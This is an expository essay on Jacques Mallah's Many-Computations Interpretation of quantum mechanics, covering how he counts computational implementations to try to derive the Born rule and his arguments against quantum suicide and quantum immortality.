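# Jacques Mallah's Many-Computations Interpretation and the case against quantum immortality

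## What problem was the Many-Computations Interpretation meant to solve?

The Many-Computations Interpretation (MCI) is a version of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In a many-worlds theory, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality, so its supporters have to explain why experimenters see some outcomes more often than others. The physicist Jacques Mallah proposed to explain these frequencies by counting observers, treating each observer as a computation that a physical system carries out. This approach also led him to reject quantum immortality, the claim that if many-worlds is true, each person should expect to keep experiencing life through every cause of death.

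### Mallah and the everything-list

Mallah worked these ideas out mostly in mailing-list posts, preprints and a blog. The mailing list was the everything-list, which the computer engineer Wei Dai founded in January 1998. In the announcement, Dai (1998) invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and suggested papers by Nick Bostrom, Juergen Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark as a basis. One of Dai's opening questions was whether, before looking at the universe, we should expect it to contain many observers. Much of the list's later debate was about how to reason as one observer among many.

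Mallah joined the list as a graduate student at New York University. By 16 November 1998 he had told its members that many worlds do not imply immortality, in a message that Finney (1998), another member, quoted to disagree with. Two months later, in *The implementation problem* (1999), he wrote about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. The central idea of the MCI appears in a reply to Bostrom of 20 April 1999, where Mallah (1999) took probabilities "to just be proportional to the number of implementations of each computation". An implementation is one instance of a physical system carrying out a given computation. He also pointed Bostrom to a web page with a longer version, so the idea is somewhat older than the message.

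Mallah then wrote three preprints. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) sets out the theory, and *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) argues against its best-known competitor. The third, from 2009, is about immortality. On his blog, *Ontology & Quantum Mechanics*, Mallah writes that he tends to support both many worlds and the computational view of mind, but tries to lay out the difficulties of each.

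### Probability when everything happens

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. In the textbook account, a measurement interrupts this process, and the wavefunction collapses at random onto one outcome. In 1957, Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse, so that the wavefunction always follows the equation. After a measurement, it then contains a part for each outcome, called a branch, which includes a version of the experimenter who sees that outcome. The theory gives each branch a number called its squared amplitude, and these numbers add up to one.

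The Born rule equates the probability of a measurement outcome with its squared amplitude, and experiments confirm it very well.

If a measurement has two outcomes, A with squared amplitude 2/3 and B with 1/3, experimenters who repeat it 900 times see A about 600 times. Under many worlds, both outcomes happen each time. If there is one experimenter who sees A and one who sees B, the natural guess is that each outcome has probability 1/2, which doesn't match the experiments. After 900 measurements there is a branch for every possible sequence of results, and in nearly all of these sequences A occurs close to 450 times rather than the observed 600.

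A second difficulty is that it is not obvious what the 2/3 could be a probability of. The theory is deterministic, and an experimenter who knows the wavefunction knows in advance that both results will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026) describes one way the experimenter could still be ignorant of something. The experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and assistants carry the sleeper to room A or room B according to the result. On waking, with eyes still closed, each version of the experimenter can sensibly ask "Which room am I in?" This gives probability a meaning but not a value, so proponents of this approach have to add, as a postulate, that the sleeper should bet in line with squared amplitude.

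Mallah gives several reasons not to just add the postulate. The wavefunction might already imply some other rule, such as equal odds for every outcome, in which case many worlds is false and no postulate can rescue it. The postulate would also leave the physics unchanged and apply only to what conscious observers see, so it looks like a law linking matter to a separate realm of mind. Anyone who accepts one such law will find it hard to reject others. Finally, an extra law makes the theory less simple, and simplicity is the main reason to believe it.

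### Computations, measure and effective probability

Mallah holds that deriving the probability of an observation requires a theory of what an observer is. He adopts computationalism, which Mallah (2014) describes as the idea that implementing certain computations gives rise to mental states. On this view, a brain is conscious because of the structure of its activity, and anything else with the right structure would be conscious too.

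The same gap exists in classical physics, where it matters little. Mallah's example is the probability of being female. If female brains generate more conscious experiences per hour than male ones, the true probability could be 75%, and a population count would not reveal it. Each person can check only once, by looking in a mirror, and one result per person is little evidence. Quantum experiments are a similar check, but anyone can repeat them thousands of times, and the results show a pattern that needs explaining.

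Mallah uses *measure* to mean the amount of consciousness having a given experience. It works like a head count. The *effective probability* of an outcome is the measure of observers who see it, divided by the total measure. Mallah gives the example of three computer brains, two running the same computation and the third running a different one. The effective probability of being one of the identical pair is 2/3. This number is the pair's share of the observers and doesn't depend on any chance process.

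In the measurement above, the Born rule will hold if the wavefunction implements twice as many observers who see A as observers who see B. Bostrom had stated this requirement in the same form in the April 1999 exchange, and had added that the total number of copies of a person should stay roughly constant over time, apart from deaths. If every measurement doubled the copies, almost all of a person's copies would live near the end of the universe.

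Measure in this sense is not the same thing as squared amplitude, although some writers on many worlds use the word that way. Mallah (1999), in a message copied to the physicist Don Page, identified it with what Page called quantum measure multiplied by the number of observers. A branch in which everyone has died keeps its squared amplitude and has no measure at all. (The MCI is more ambitious than this formula: it aims to recover the squared amplitude itself from the count.)

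Measure can therefore fall. Suppose three branches have equal squared amplitude and one observer each, A, B and C. If C dies, the effective probability of being A rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though A's measure hasn't changed. Mallah concludes that measure is the quantity with real significance and that probability is only derived from it. Most of his case against other people's derivations of the Born rule builds on this example.

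### Gleason and Zurek

In 1957, Gleason proved that if the probability of a wavefunction's component never depends on which other components accompany it, that probability must be the component's squared amplitude. Philosophers call this independence noncontextuality. Gleason's theorem is often offered as a derivation of the Born rule for many worlds.

Mallah objects that the death of C changes the probability of A. Effective probability is therefore contextual, and the theorem does not apply to it.

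A defender can easily answer that the squared amplitude of A was 1/3 all along, and that it rises to 1/2 only because we set aside the cases with no survivor. Mallah largely agrees. In his view, the rule physicists really believe is squared amplitude multiplied by the number of living observers, which he calls the Anthropic Born Rule. But he argues that to derive this rule from Gleason's theorem, one must first show that, apart from its obvious dependence on the number of observers, measure is proportional to some noncontextual quantity with a constant total. That is most of what the derivation was supposed to prove. I think the objection succeeds as a point about the burden of proof, but it does not show that the Born rule is false.

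Mallah also has a short proof that measure itself cannot be noncontextual in general. Let Dead, Alive and Dead₂ be three distinct states, with an observer only in Alive, and define

Ψ₁ = (Dead + Alive)/√2 and Ψ₂ = (Dead − Alive)/√2.

The combination (Ψ₁ + Dead₂)/√2 contains Alive with amplitude 1/2, so it has nonzero measure. Replacing Dead₂ with Ψ₂ cancels the Alive terms, so (Ψ₁ + Ψ₂)/√2 is Dead and has zero measure. If the measure of Ψ₁ did not depend on the other term, the replacement could not have lowered the total, because Dead₂ contributed nothing and measure is never negative.

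As Mallah points out, the proof relies on treating Ψ₁, a mixture of dead and alive, as a legitimate component. Someone who allows only one preferred way of dividing up the wavefunction (a preferred basis) can therefore reject the proof. Mallah accepts this because talk of "brain states" seems to him to presuppose a preferred basis anyway, and he takes positions in space to supply it. Randall (2016) takes the opposite side in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*. Squared amplitude is the only measure that does not depend on a choice of basis, and Randall holds that counting observers or worlds conflicts with the realism about the wavefunction on which Everett's approach rests.

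Wojciech Zurek's derivation uses a symmetry of two entangled systems in the state (A1 + B2)/√2, where A always accompanies 1 and B always accompanies 2. Swapping 1 and 2 on the second system can undo a swap of A and B on the first. Zurek argues from this that A and B must be equally probable, assuming that A has the same probability as its partner 1. Mallah replies that there may be no observers in state 1, in which case it has no effective probability to compare. An outsider who measures both systems will find A and 1 together, but that result only describes what the outsider observes. As Mallah says, his own alternative rules are therefore incompatible with Zurek's assumptions, but those assumptions don't disprove them.

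### Wallace's axioms and Bob's inheritance

David Deutsch and David Wallace define probability by how an agent bets. An agent who is indifferent between $20 only in the branches with outcome A and $10 in every branch is treating A as having probability 1/2. Deutsch and Wallace then try to prove that a rational agent must bet according to squared amplitude.

In Wallace's 2005 version, the crucial premise is Equivalence, the principle that outcomes with equal squared amplitude deserve equal likelihood. In the example with squared amplitudes 2/3 and 1/3, the experimenter who sees A can make a further measurement that splits that branch into two equal halves. This gives three branches of 1/3 each, which are equally likely by Equivalence. Two of them contain A, so A has likelihood 2/3. Mallah objects that Equivalence just restates the Born rule, and that the talk of decisions adds nothing to it.

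Wallace does argue for Equivalence. His fallback argument is that branches have no definite number, because they separate gradually and any boundary between them is partly a convention. An agent therefore cannot care how many there are, which leaves squared amplitude. Mallah accepts the premise about branches but rejects the inference. If probability depends on a count and there is nothing to count, many worlds may have no probabilities. Squared amplitude is also not the only candidate left. The philosopher David Albert had jokingly suggested, to make a point, squared amplitude multiplied by the observer's body mass.

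Wallace's 2009 proof drops Equivalence as a premise and derives it from other premises, including diachronic consistency. This condition says that if an agent performs an act U, and in every resulting branch the agent's later self would prefer to follow it with V rather than V′, then the agent must already prefer U-then-V to U-then-V′. The rationale, which Mallah quotes, is that rational action takes time and is impossible if the stages of a person's life constantly conflict. According to Wallace, Albert's rule violates this condition because the agent does not care about dieting now but wants later selves in lucky branches to put on weight.

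Mallah answers with the example of Bob, who can either inherit $1 million or split into two identical copies who inherit $500,000 each. Any Bob would prefer $1 million to $500,000, but he might reasonably choose to split because there would then be twice as much of him. With invented numbers, if life with $1 million has a value of 10 and life with $500,000 has a value of 8, one Bob gives a total of 10 and two give 16. Mallah says that Wallace's axiom forbids this choice only because Wallace tacitly assumes that measure stays constant. Since squared amplitude is one of the few constant quantities available, Wallace's premises already contain his conclusion.

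The example does not quite show diachronic inconsistency, which requires a conflict over two ways of continuing after the *same* first act. If the split comes first, both copies prefer more money, and so does Bob beforehand. If splitting is one of the later options, the Bob who faces it compares 16 with 10, as the earlier Bob did, so his preferences stay consistent. Wallace's complaint about Albert's rule concerns an agent who rescales the weights to add up to one, and whose preferences do shift after a split. Mallah's agent instead uses the total over all branches, which is the sum of the totals within each.

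Bob may violate another of Wallace's principles, branching indifference, under which an agent should not care about splitting for its own sake. Wallace's defenders can reasonably reply that if Bob values having two of himself, that preference belongs in his utilities, along with his taste for money, and the probabilities can stay as they are. They can add that when a quantum measurement splits Bob, each successor has only part of the original squared amplitude, so it is not clear that anything has doubled. Mallah anticipated the point about utilities. He argues that if the number of copies can go into the utilities, so can the number of branches, and Wallace needs a separate reason to keep it out.

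That reason is still in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists indifference to branching among the central assumptions of Wallace's most recent proofs, along with consistency over time and the symmetries of the theory, and describes the papers since 2014 as mostly critical. Others have tried to assume less. Anthony Short's 2023 derivation requires, among other things, that probability cannot flow between worlds that do not interact. Simon Saunders argued in 2026 that the only axiom needed is that an action in a parallel world cannot change the probability of an event in this one. Both assumptions are appealing, but both face a challenge from Mallah's old example, in which the death of C raises the effective probability of being A. Their defenders can reply that only A's share among the survivors has changed. Mallah would still ask why squared amplitude is the right weight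 for the survivors.

Mallah's own answer requires counting something better defined than a branch. He wrote in 2007 that an implementation of a computation "can and must be precisely defined", but a year later he conceded that it was not clear how to count implementations.

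## How are computations counted, and does the count give the Born rule?

To count computations, Mallah first needs a rule for when a physical system carries one out. The obvious rule is to map the system's physical states to the computation's states and check that the two change in step, as engineers do when they treat a high voltage in a circuit as 1 and a low voltage as 0. The rule must also restrict which mappings are allowed, because otherwise almost any object carries out almost every computation. Philosophers call this the implementation problem. Without such restrictions, computationalism would be untenable, because it would imply that a rock has the same thoughts as a brain.

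### What it takes to carry out a computation

Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* (2014), illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher David Chalmers. A clock advances steadily beside a dial that never moves. Suppose we want this pair to run a complicated program. We assign each dial setting to one possible starting state of the program. Then we label each combination of dial setting and later clock reading with the state the program should have reached by then. The labels follow the program from every starting state, but only because we did all the computing when we chose them.

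Mallah's 2007 remedy is to restrict the mappings. He defines a computation as a structured set of variables, such as a string or grid of bits, with a transition rule that gives their next values, a starting state and a number of steps. A physical system carries out the computation if it meets these conditions:

1. A mapping links physical states to states of the computation. It may change over time, and it need not cover every physical state.
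2. The laws of physics guarantee that the mapped states follow the transition rule, and would have done so from any other starting state that the mapping covers.
3. The system really does begin in a physical state that maps to the computation's starting state.
4. The variables are independent. Knowing the physical quantities behind the other variables does not reveal the value of this one.

Mallah also fixes the description of the physical system in advance, using particle positions, because freedom to relabel the physics would bring the problem back. The clock and dial fail the independence condition because every variable of the program depends on the same two readings, which reveal all the other variables.

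A digital clock shows why other starting states matter. An N-bit clock counts upward in binary and returns to zero at the end. It eventually passes from any reading to any other, so it can seem to perform any step a program requires. Suppose a 3-bit program must turn 2 into 5 and 4 into 1. A clock that starts at 2 reads 5 three ticks later, but if it had started at 4 it would have read 7 instead of 1, so it does not carry out the program. We could try to fix the mapping by relabelling the final readings, but for a complicated program each bit of the new labels would depend on several bits of the clock, and the variables would usually fail the independence test.

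Chalmers proposed a simpler version of independence, in which each variable depends on a different region of space. Mallah shows that this is too weak, using the example of a scale with places for eight weights, each twice as heavy as the last. Each pointer position corresponds to exactly one combination of weights, so we can label it "prime" or "not prime" to match the binary number that the weights represent. We can also let a missing weight stand for 1 in some places, so that the empty scale "computes" that 00010001, or seventeen, is prime. Mallah's revised criterion excludes the scale by adding that the physical state behind an answer must not give more information about the earlier inputs than the answer does.

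Quantum mechanics requires Mallah to relax his test for independence in one way. A wavefunction assigns an amplitude to every possible arrangement of all the particles, and physicists call the space of these arrangements *configuration space*. The positions of two particles therefore depend on the same wavefunction, so they would fail a strict test. Mallah counts them as independent because they reflect separate dimensions of the underlying system. Similarly, in a grid of lamps with exactly one lit, the lit lamp's row and column both depend on the whole grid, but shuffling the rows never changes its column, and shuffling the columns never changes its row. Under the relaxed test, a quantum system can carry out the ordinary computations of a brain or a laptop.

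The condition about other starting states is controversial. The philosopher Tim Maudlin described a computer that handles its actual input with simple machinery and would need extra machinery for any other input. Disconnecting the idle extra machinery changes nothing that actually happens in the computer, so it seems odd that this could remove its consciousness. Mallah replies that the disconnected machine still carries out a closely related computation, which may be enough for consciousness. A device that only replays a recording of the right activity does not carry out such a computation.

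Even with these restrictions, one machine carries out many computations at once. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage means 1, and OR if it means 0. Both readings pass Mallah's test. Stoica argues from such ambiguity that thinking cannot be computation, because a computer would have different and possibly opposite thoughts at the same time, while a human mind does not. Mallah can accept the ambiguity, because he already holds that one system can implement many minds, as the Earth does. Two conscious computations in one machine would be two thinkers, and neither would need to notice any ambiguity. But if some of the alternative computations in an ordinary brain are conscious, they must be counted too, and Mallah leaves it to neuroscience and AI research to find out which computations are conscious.

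### Why counting needs its own rule

A valid mapping shows that a system carries out a computation, but the number of valid mappings is a poor guide to how many times it does so. Suppose each switch in a computer can take any whole-number value from −n to n, and every switch is currently at +s or −s. The program uses only the sign. A mapping can be defined for any list of magnitudes that includes s. Each of the other n − 1 magnitudes can be on the list or off it, so there are 2^(n−1) valid mappings. For n = 10 that is 512, and for n = 20 it is more than half a million.

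Mallah thinks it obvious that this machine performs the computation once. Otherwise a being with larger switches in its brain would count as a huge population. The 512 mappings are not separate implementations, because we cannot start them in different states from one another. Mallah therefore sets the measure of a conscious computation equal to the largest number of *independent* implementations that the system contains.

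For ordinary computers, the number of independent implementations of a computation is typically the number of machines running the program. For a wavefunction, the number depends on what "independent" means. Mallah compares three definitions, which he calls MCII #1, #2 and #3 (for "measure counting implementation independence").

MCII #1 reuses the test for variables, counting two implementations separately if the variables of one are independent of the variables of the other. To get the largest count, we divide configuration space into regions as small as the computation allows and find an implementation in each. Amplitude doesn't affect the count, because a faint wave goes through the same steps as a strong one. In the earlier measurement, outcome A has squared amplitude 2/3 and outcome B has 1/3. If the two branches fill similar volumes of configuration space, A and B get about the same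 measure, which contradicts experiment.

Under MCII #2, implementations count separately if we could have set up the whole system so that each began in any of its states, whatever the others were doing. In quantum mechanics, this amounts to counting orthogonal (mathematically perpendicular) components of the wavefunction, which stay orthogonal as they evolve. The physics of black holes suggests that a finite volume has only finitely many such components. If we use all of them, the count is again the same for A and B. If there are infinitely many, the ratio of the counts is undefined until we specify how to approach infinity, which gives Mallah some room to recover the Born rule.

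MCII #3 keeps the strict test for the starting state, but allows several implementations to share a starting state if they rely on different ranges of physical values at the end. We can picture an amplitude, which is a complex number, as a point on a plane. A stronger wave covers a larger area of that plane, and the area grows with the square of the amplitude, so the number of implementations might too. But copying a result, or simply letting it persist, could also create extra implementations. Mallah finds this strange, and for most of the paper he assumes that MCII #3 is false.

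### The equal-norm conjecture

Mallah's most direct route to the Born rule combines MCII #2 with his Equal Norm Regularization Conjecture. We cut the wavefunction into orthogonal pieces of equal squared amplitude, count the pieces in each branch, and then let the size of the pieces shrink towards zero.

If each piece has squared amplitude 1/300, outcome A contains 200 pieces and outcome B contains 100, so the effective probability of A is 200/300, or 2/3, as the Born rule requires. The ratio stays the same as the pieces shrink. With pieces of 1/3000, A contains 2,000 and B contains 1,000. For a given piece size, the total number of pieces also stays constant when branches split, because the squared amplitudes always add up to one. This meets Bostrom's requirement that a person's copies should not multiply over time.

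The result depends entirely on how we divide A and B. If we divided each into 150 pieces, each would have a probability of 1/2. Mallah's argument for pieces of equal length is geometrical. By Pythagoras's theorem, N perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector whose squared length is N times that of each one. This is a natural way to assign a length to a vector built from N components, and the conjecture applies the same idea in reverse.

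This is weak support, and Mallah largely concedes the point. He imagines a critic objecting that he chose the conjecture because it is equivalent to the Born rule, "with little independent motivation", and calls the objection "not without merit". He claims only that the MCI *could* imply the Born rule and need not imply a wrong one. In 2014 he considered the related idea that physically larger parts of a system have more measure, but wrote that it "assumes what it is meant to explain" when used to derive the Born rule.

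The conjecture also has a physical difficulty. Dividing a wave in a finite region into more orthogonal pieces requires shorter wavelengths and therefore higher energies, and quantum gravity probably limits how far this can go. Mallah suggests finding the extra components in distant parts of an infinite universe, but then the odds in a laboratory depend on how we divide up remote regions of space.

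### Deriving the rule from noise

In his other main approach, Mallah tries to derive squared amplitude from the physics. If faint random waves filled all of configuration space, they would disturb any computation that relies on a small region, because the system would no longer reliably follow the transition rule. A mapping can overcome the noise by combining a larger volume V.

Let A now stand for the amplitude of the branch and n for the level of the noise. The useful signal all pulls in the same direction, so its total grows as A × V. The noise is random and partly cancels itself, so its total grows only as n × √V. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

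A√V / n.

If a reliable computation needs this ratio to be at least R, the smallest usable volume is

V = R²n² / A².

The number of implementations that fit into a fixed total volume is inversely proportional to V, the volume each one requires, so it is proportional to A²/n². If the noise n is uniform, the number is proportional to the squared amplitude A², which is the Born rule. In a comment below his 2009 blog post *MWI proposals that include modifications of physics*, Mallah gives the simplest case, in which halving the amplitude quadruples the volume each implementation requires, so a quarter as many fit.

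Mallah argues that such faint noise can matter even in a branch where the wave is strong, because it matters at the edges of the branch, and in a space with very many dimensions almost all of the volume is near the edge. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for example, the outermost 1% of the radius contains more than 99.99% of the volume.

The noise still needs a source. One possibility is other branches, since each has a faint tail that extends into its neighbours. But these tails would be stronger in some places than in others. Suppose an experimenter launches a rocket if a particle's spin is up and does nothing if it is down. The launch moves the "up" branch into an unusual part of configuration space, where few other branches disturb it. If the noise there is half as strong, the formula gives that branch four times as many implementations, and the effective probability of "up" rises from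 50% to 80%. Mallah calls this the Rocket Problem. He notes that laboratory tests of the Born rule rarely have such large consequences, so experiments may not have ruled the effect out. Even so, he tentatively concludes that noise from other branches does not work.

Uniform noise would avoid the Rocket Problem. Mallah considers radiation caused by the cosmological constant, which would be uniform but is probably too faint to matter. The remaining option is that the universe began with low-level noise everywhere in configuration space. This is new physics, and it creates a problem with Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance from random fluctuations. Configuration space is so vast that the noise might produce more of them than there are ordinary observers, in which case most observers would not see an orderly world like ours. Mallah says the noise approach will not be convincing until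 someone deals with this problem.

The noise idea developed from the economist Robin Hanson's 2003 "mangled worlds" proposal. Hanson counts the worlds within each branch, which are numerous because microscopic collisions keep splitting the branch into unequal parts. The sizes of these worlds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Hanson argues that large worlds interfere with very small ones and "mangle" them, so that only worlds above some minimum size contain observers. If that minimum falls in the right range and is the same for every branch, the number of surviving worlds in a branch is proportional to the branch's squared amplitude.

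Mallah doubts that the minimum would be the same everywhere. Worlds interfere noticeably only with others that closely resemble them, so a small branch would contain smaller worlds but also face weaker interference. He also thinks Hanson greatly overestimates the interference. For one world to mangle a visibly different one, something like a dead cat would have to turn into a living cat by quantum tunnelling. Mallah's version counts implementations and lets faint worlds combine to overcome the noise, whereas Hanson discards them. But if the noise comes from other branches, Mallah's version has the same problem with uniformity, in the form of the Rocket Problem.

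### Verdict and fallbacks

In the 2007 paper, Mallah concludes that the Born rule could follow from the MCI under certain assumptions, but he does not show that it must. He writes that it is unclear what probabilities computationalism predicts for quantum mechanics, mainly because it is unclear how to count computations. If no acceptable way of counting gives the Born rule, he would rather change the physics than give up computationalism.

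Mallah's main fallback is continuum Bohmian mechanics. In ordinary pilot-wave theory, the wavefunction guides a set of particles that have definite positions. Mallah thinks adding one set of particles doesn't help, because the wave still implements all its own observers, who vastly outnumber any made of particles. The continuum version adds infinitely many sets, spread like a fluid with density proportional to squared amplitude. Observers based on the particles could then be the majority, and counting them would give the Born rule. In *MWI proposals that include modifications of physics*, Mallah calls this one of the few interpretations that seem to work, at least outside relativity. But it needs a preferred frame of reference, and in the comments he compares the particles to Ptolemy's epicycles, because they give the right answer without explaining it.

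Another fallback is digital physics, in which the wavefunction can take only discrete values. The smallest possible value would provide the uniform minimum that Hanson's argument requires, and could also remove the faint waves that produce Boltzmann brains. But the wavefunction keeps spreading into new parts of configuration space, so its values keep shrinking. Eventually they would reach the minimum, and the evolution of the universe would stop or change radically. Mallah calls this "the Crash". Both fallbacks also lose some of the simplicity that made many worlds attractive.

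Mallah's later statements about the count are inconsistent. In the 2011 revision of *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009), he writes that he has argued elsewhere that the number of implementations "is proportional to the squared amplitude in each branch", thus explaining the Born rule. This claim is stronger than anything the 2007 paper establishes. Later in the same preprint, he writes more cautiously that the MCI might explain the rule "or at least" make it viable. By September 2011, he thought that the counting choices that seemed most natural to him apparently do not give the Born rule under standard physics.

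In 2014 Mallah called the question open and gave a reason why it is so hard. A criterion for implementation faces a strict test because it has to exclude rocks and clocks. A counting rule faces few comparable tests, because all the implementations it weighs exist and the question can't be investigated directly by experiment.

There is little evidence that other physicists have adopted the MCI. Mallah's 2014 paper lists the original MCI preprint as an unpublished manuscript, seven years after he posted it. When a commenter on the 2009 blog post, apparently Hanson, asked for a link about the noise idea, Mallah could offer only that preprint.

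Mallah's argument against quantum immortality does not depend on whether counting computations gives the Born rule. In that argument, he assumes that the rule holds and that measure is proportional to squared amplitude in the branches where a person is alive.

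## Why does Mallah say that surviving in some branch is not survival enough?

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment in which a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes decides whether an experimenter lives or instantly dies. The experimenter has a 50% chance of survival if there is only one world, but if the many-worlds interpretation is true, both outcomes happen and the experimenter is always alive in some branch. Some people conclude that the experimenter should expect to survive with certainty, however often the event is repeated. Quantum immortality extends this reasoning to every cause of death, since a person escapes almost any danger in some branch, however small its amplitude.

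The physicist Euan Squires described the thought experiment in a 1986 book, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the logician Bruno Marchal published versions of it soon afterwards. Everett may have had the idea much earlier. One biographer reports that he believed his theory guaranteed him immortality, though another doubts it.

The physicist Max Tegmark made the idea famous in 1997. He reasoned that exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the event, and that death comes too fast to notice, so the experimenter is certain to perceive survival. Tegmark did not extend this to ordinary deaths, because most people die gradually. He suspected that his own awareness would fade in old age until little was left. He later changed his mind about the idealised case, and now expects only the normal chance of survival.

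Mallah wrote his 2009 preprint partly because he feared that belief in quantum immortality would lead to deaths. In *Forever and Again* (2018), Turchin defends a form of the idea but calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because someone who attempts it should expect to survive with lasting injuries.

### Half as many people, all of them survivors

Mallah argues that people who infer certain survival confuse effective probability with measure. If the experimenter's measure is 1 before the first run, it is 1/2 afterwards, because the branch with a living experimenter has half the original squared amplitude. All the remaining observers are survivors, so the effective probability of having survived is 1/2 divided by 1/2, or 100%. After ten runs the measure is 1/1024, but the effective probability is still 100%. Similarly, if 1,024 people went into a building and only one came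 out, everyone who came out would be alive, but 1,023 people would be missing.

An outcome's measure and its share of the total measure are easy to confuse because they usually rise and fall together. When a measurement splits a person and nobody dies, the total stays constant, so each outcome's share is proportional to its measure. When the person dies in some branches, the total falls, so each surviving outcome has a larger share without having any more measure. This argument assumes only that measure is proportional to squared amplitude, and doesn't depend on the Many-Computations Interpretation.

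According to Mallah, someone who expects to survive for certain must believe that a consciousness follows one branch at random, and that the only branches it can follow are those in which the person lives. Many worlds supports neither belief. All the person's later versions exist, and no extra fact makes one of them the version that the earlier consciousness moved into. Mallah allows that imagining a random choice of branch can be a useful guide to decisions, provided that the choice includes the branches in which the person dies.

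### Planets, delayed deaths and harmless measurements

Mallah supports the diagnosis with an example that involves no quantum mechanics. A large enough universe contains many planets almost exactly like Earth, with people identical to us. Suppose 1,000 of these people each take the same risk, and small physical differences between their planets cause half of them to die. Each one has taken an ordinary, very dangerous gamble, and the 500 survivors on other planets don't make it safe.

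A defender of certain survival can object that each of these people has a separate body and fate, whereas in the quantum case a single person splits. Mallah thinks physical separateness is irrelevant. He says a person would have nothing to fear from a *Star Trek* transporter that made them vanish and created an exact copy elsewhere at the same moment. The atoms in our bodies change over time anyway, and most supporters of many worlds hold a view of the mind on which there is no deeper fact about who is the same person as whom. Mallah concludes that the real harm in both cases is the fall in population.

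The transporter example can also support the opposing view. If a copy elsewhere is enough for survival, the people who died on their own planets survive through their copies on other planets. Turchin accepts this and calls it "big world immortality". He argues that anyone willing to travel by a machine that destroys them on Earth and rebuilds them on Mars should also accept a distant copy as survival. He acknowledges, however, that the machine starts and ends with one traveller, while the planets start with 1,000 people and end with 500.

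Mallah therefore needs a reason to think that the number of copies matters. He points out that a universe large enough to contain copies of us would also contain Boltzmann brains, which form by chance. These come in far more varieties than evolved brains do, but each variety has far fewer copies. If we counted varieties and ignored copies, a typical observer would be a Boltzmann brain. This is a good reason to count copies when estimating what kind of observer one is, but it doesn't show that anyone has to care how many copies there will be tomorrow.

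Mallah next argues from a case in which the fatal outcome leaves the experimenter conscious for several minutes. During that time, half of the copies are unharmed and half are dying, and Mallah takes it as obvious that running the experiment was a bad idea. When the dying copies are gone, the others have gained nothing, because consciousness cannot jump into them from the dead. If the deaths are instantaneous, the survivors end up in exactly the same physical state as they do when the deaths are slow, so Mallah infers that the final situation is no better.

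In *A defense on QI*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Mallah's preprint, two commenters disagree about the case against quantum immortality. One considers it valid. The other objects that the argument about delayed deaths equivocates, moving from the badness of being hurt to the badness of dying unhurt, and never addresses immortality itself.

The objection has some force, because the delayed version is so bad partly because some copies suffer and know they are dying, which instant death prevents. A fairer test would leave the doomed copies comfortable for ten minutes without knowing they were doomed. Each copy could then reasonably think it had a 50% chance of being one of them. Shortening the delay from ten minutes to one second doesn't seem to make the experiment any better. A defender of certain survival has to say that the loss disappears when the delay reaches zero.

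Mallah gives a related answer to Tegmark's point about gradual death. A copy fading in one branch does not affect the fully conscious copies in other branches, which would be no different if that copy had died suddenly. Mallah holds that people are not immortal, because the branches in which they are fully conscious have less and less measure over time.

He also argues that the opposing view, in which the surviving branch keeps the experimenter's full measure of 1, has absurd consequences. If the deadly event were replaced with a harmless measurement of a particle's spin, which can come out up or down, nothing would change in the "up" branch, where the experimenter was going to live anyway. That branch should therefore still have a measure of 1. By the same reasoning, the "down" branch would also have a measure of 1, doubling the total. Ten harmless measurements would turn one person into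 the equivalent of 1,024. Measuring spins would create human life just as having babies does, and Mallah remarks that failing to do it would be criminal.

This argument assumes that events in one branch do not affect the amount of consciousness in another. Mallah's 2008 proof about dead and alive states shows that this assumption can fail when parts of the wavefunction overlap and cancel. But once a measurement has separated two branches, they practically never overlap again, so the assumption is reasonable here.

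### What to want when every outcome happens

An experimenter who knows the wavefunction faces no uncertainty, so the usual theory of risky choices has nothing to work on. Mallah, building on work by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, says that such a person should choose the future they most want, caring about each branch in proportion to its measure. He expresses the total utility of a choice as

U = Σᵢ Σₚ mᵢₚ qᵢₚ

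where *i* runs over the branches and *p* over the people and animals in them. The measure of each person in each branch is *m*, and *q* is the quality of that person's life, per unit of measure, as the chooser judges it. If these quantities change over time, the sum must cover the whole period.

Suppose an experimenter's life has a quality of 10, and a prize would raise the survivor's quality to 15. Refusing gives a total of 1 × 10 = 10, while taking part gives 1/2 × 15 = 7.5, so the experimenter should refuse, even though taking part would raise the average quality of life among the remaining copies from 10 to 15. The full sum also includes friends and family, who exist in both branches and whose lives become much worse in one of them.

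Mallah concedes that "there is no such thing as a correct or incorrect utility function", so his formula cannot persuade someone who cares only about the average. The argument works only for someone who thinks that more conscious life is better, other things being equal.

Mallah believes that nearly everyone is such a person. To test this, he asks people whether they would rather relive the same moments of their lives or die. In all his many discussions with believers in quantum suicide, he concluded that they wanted more measure and had not realised they would lose it. This evidence is informal, and his question is about extra time, not extra copies. A person could want a longer life without caring how many copies live it at once.

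Turchin describes the same division with a lottery that offers a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 and kills the player unless they win. The average winnings are $1,000 among the surviving copies but $100 across all branches. A mother who played to pay for her child's treatment would leave the child without treatment, and without a mother, in nine branches out of ten. Turchin thinks most human values are "world-caring" in this way, because evolution favours those who have descendants in the largest share of worlds. But someone who cares only about their own experiences could ignore the branches where they have none.

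The philosopher David Papineau had already defended something close to Mallah's position in 2003. He argued that if an outcome is valuable to someone because it contains their future experiences, an outcome without those experiences must be worth less. Paul Tappenden replied in 2004 that people should weight branches by squared amplitude when they survive in all of them, but that this gives them no reason to do so when some branches are fatal.

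Mallah thinks Tappenden must be assuming that a person's total measure stays constant, so that the surviving branches gain more consciousness whenever the person dies in other branches. Mallah sees no physical process that could do this. He adds that the total is not well defined, because there is no clear line between a copy of me who has lived a different life and a stranger who merely resembles me.

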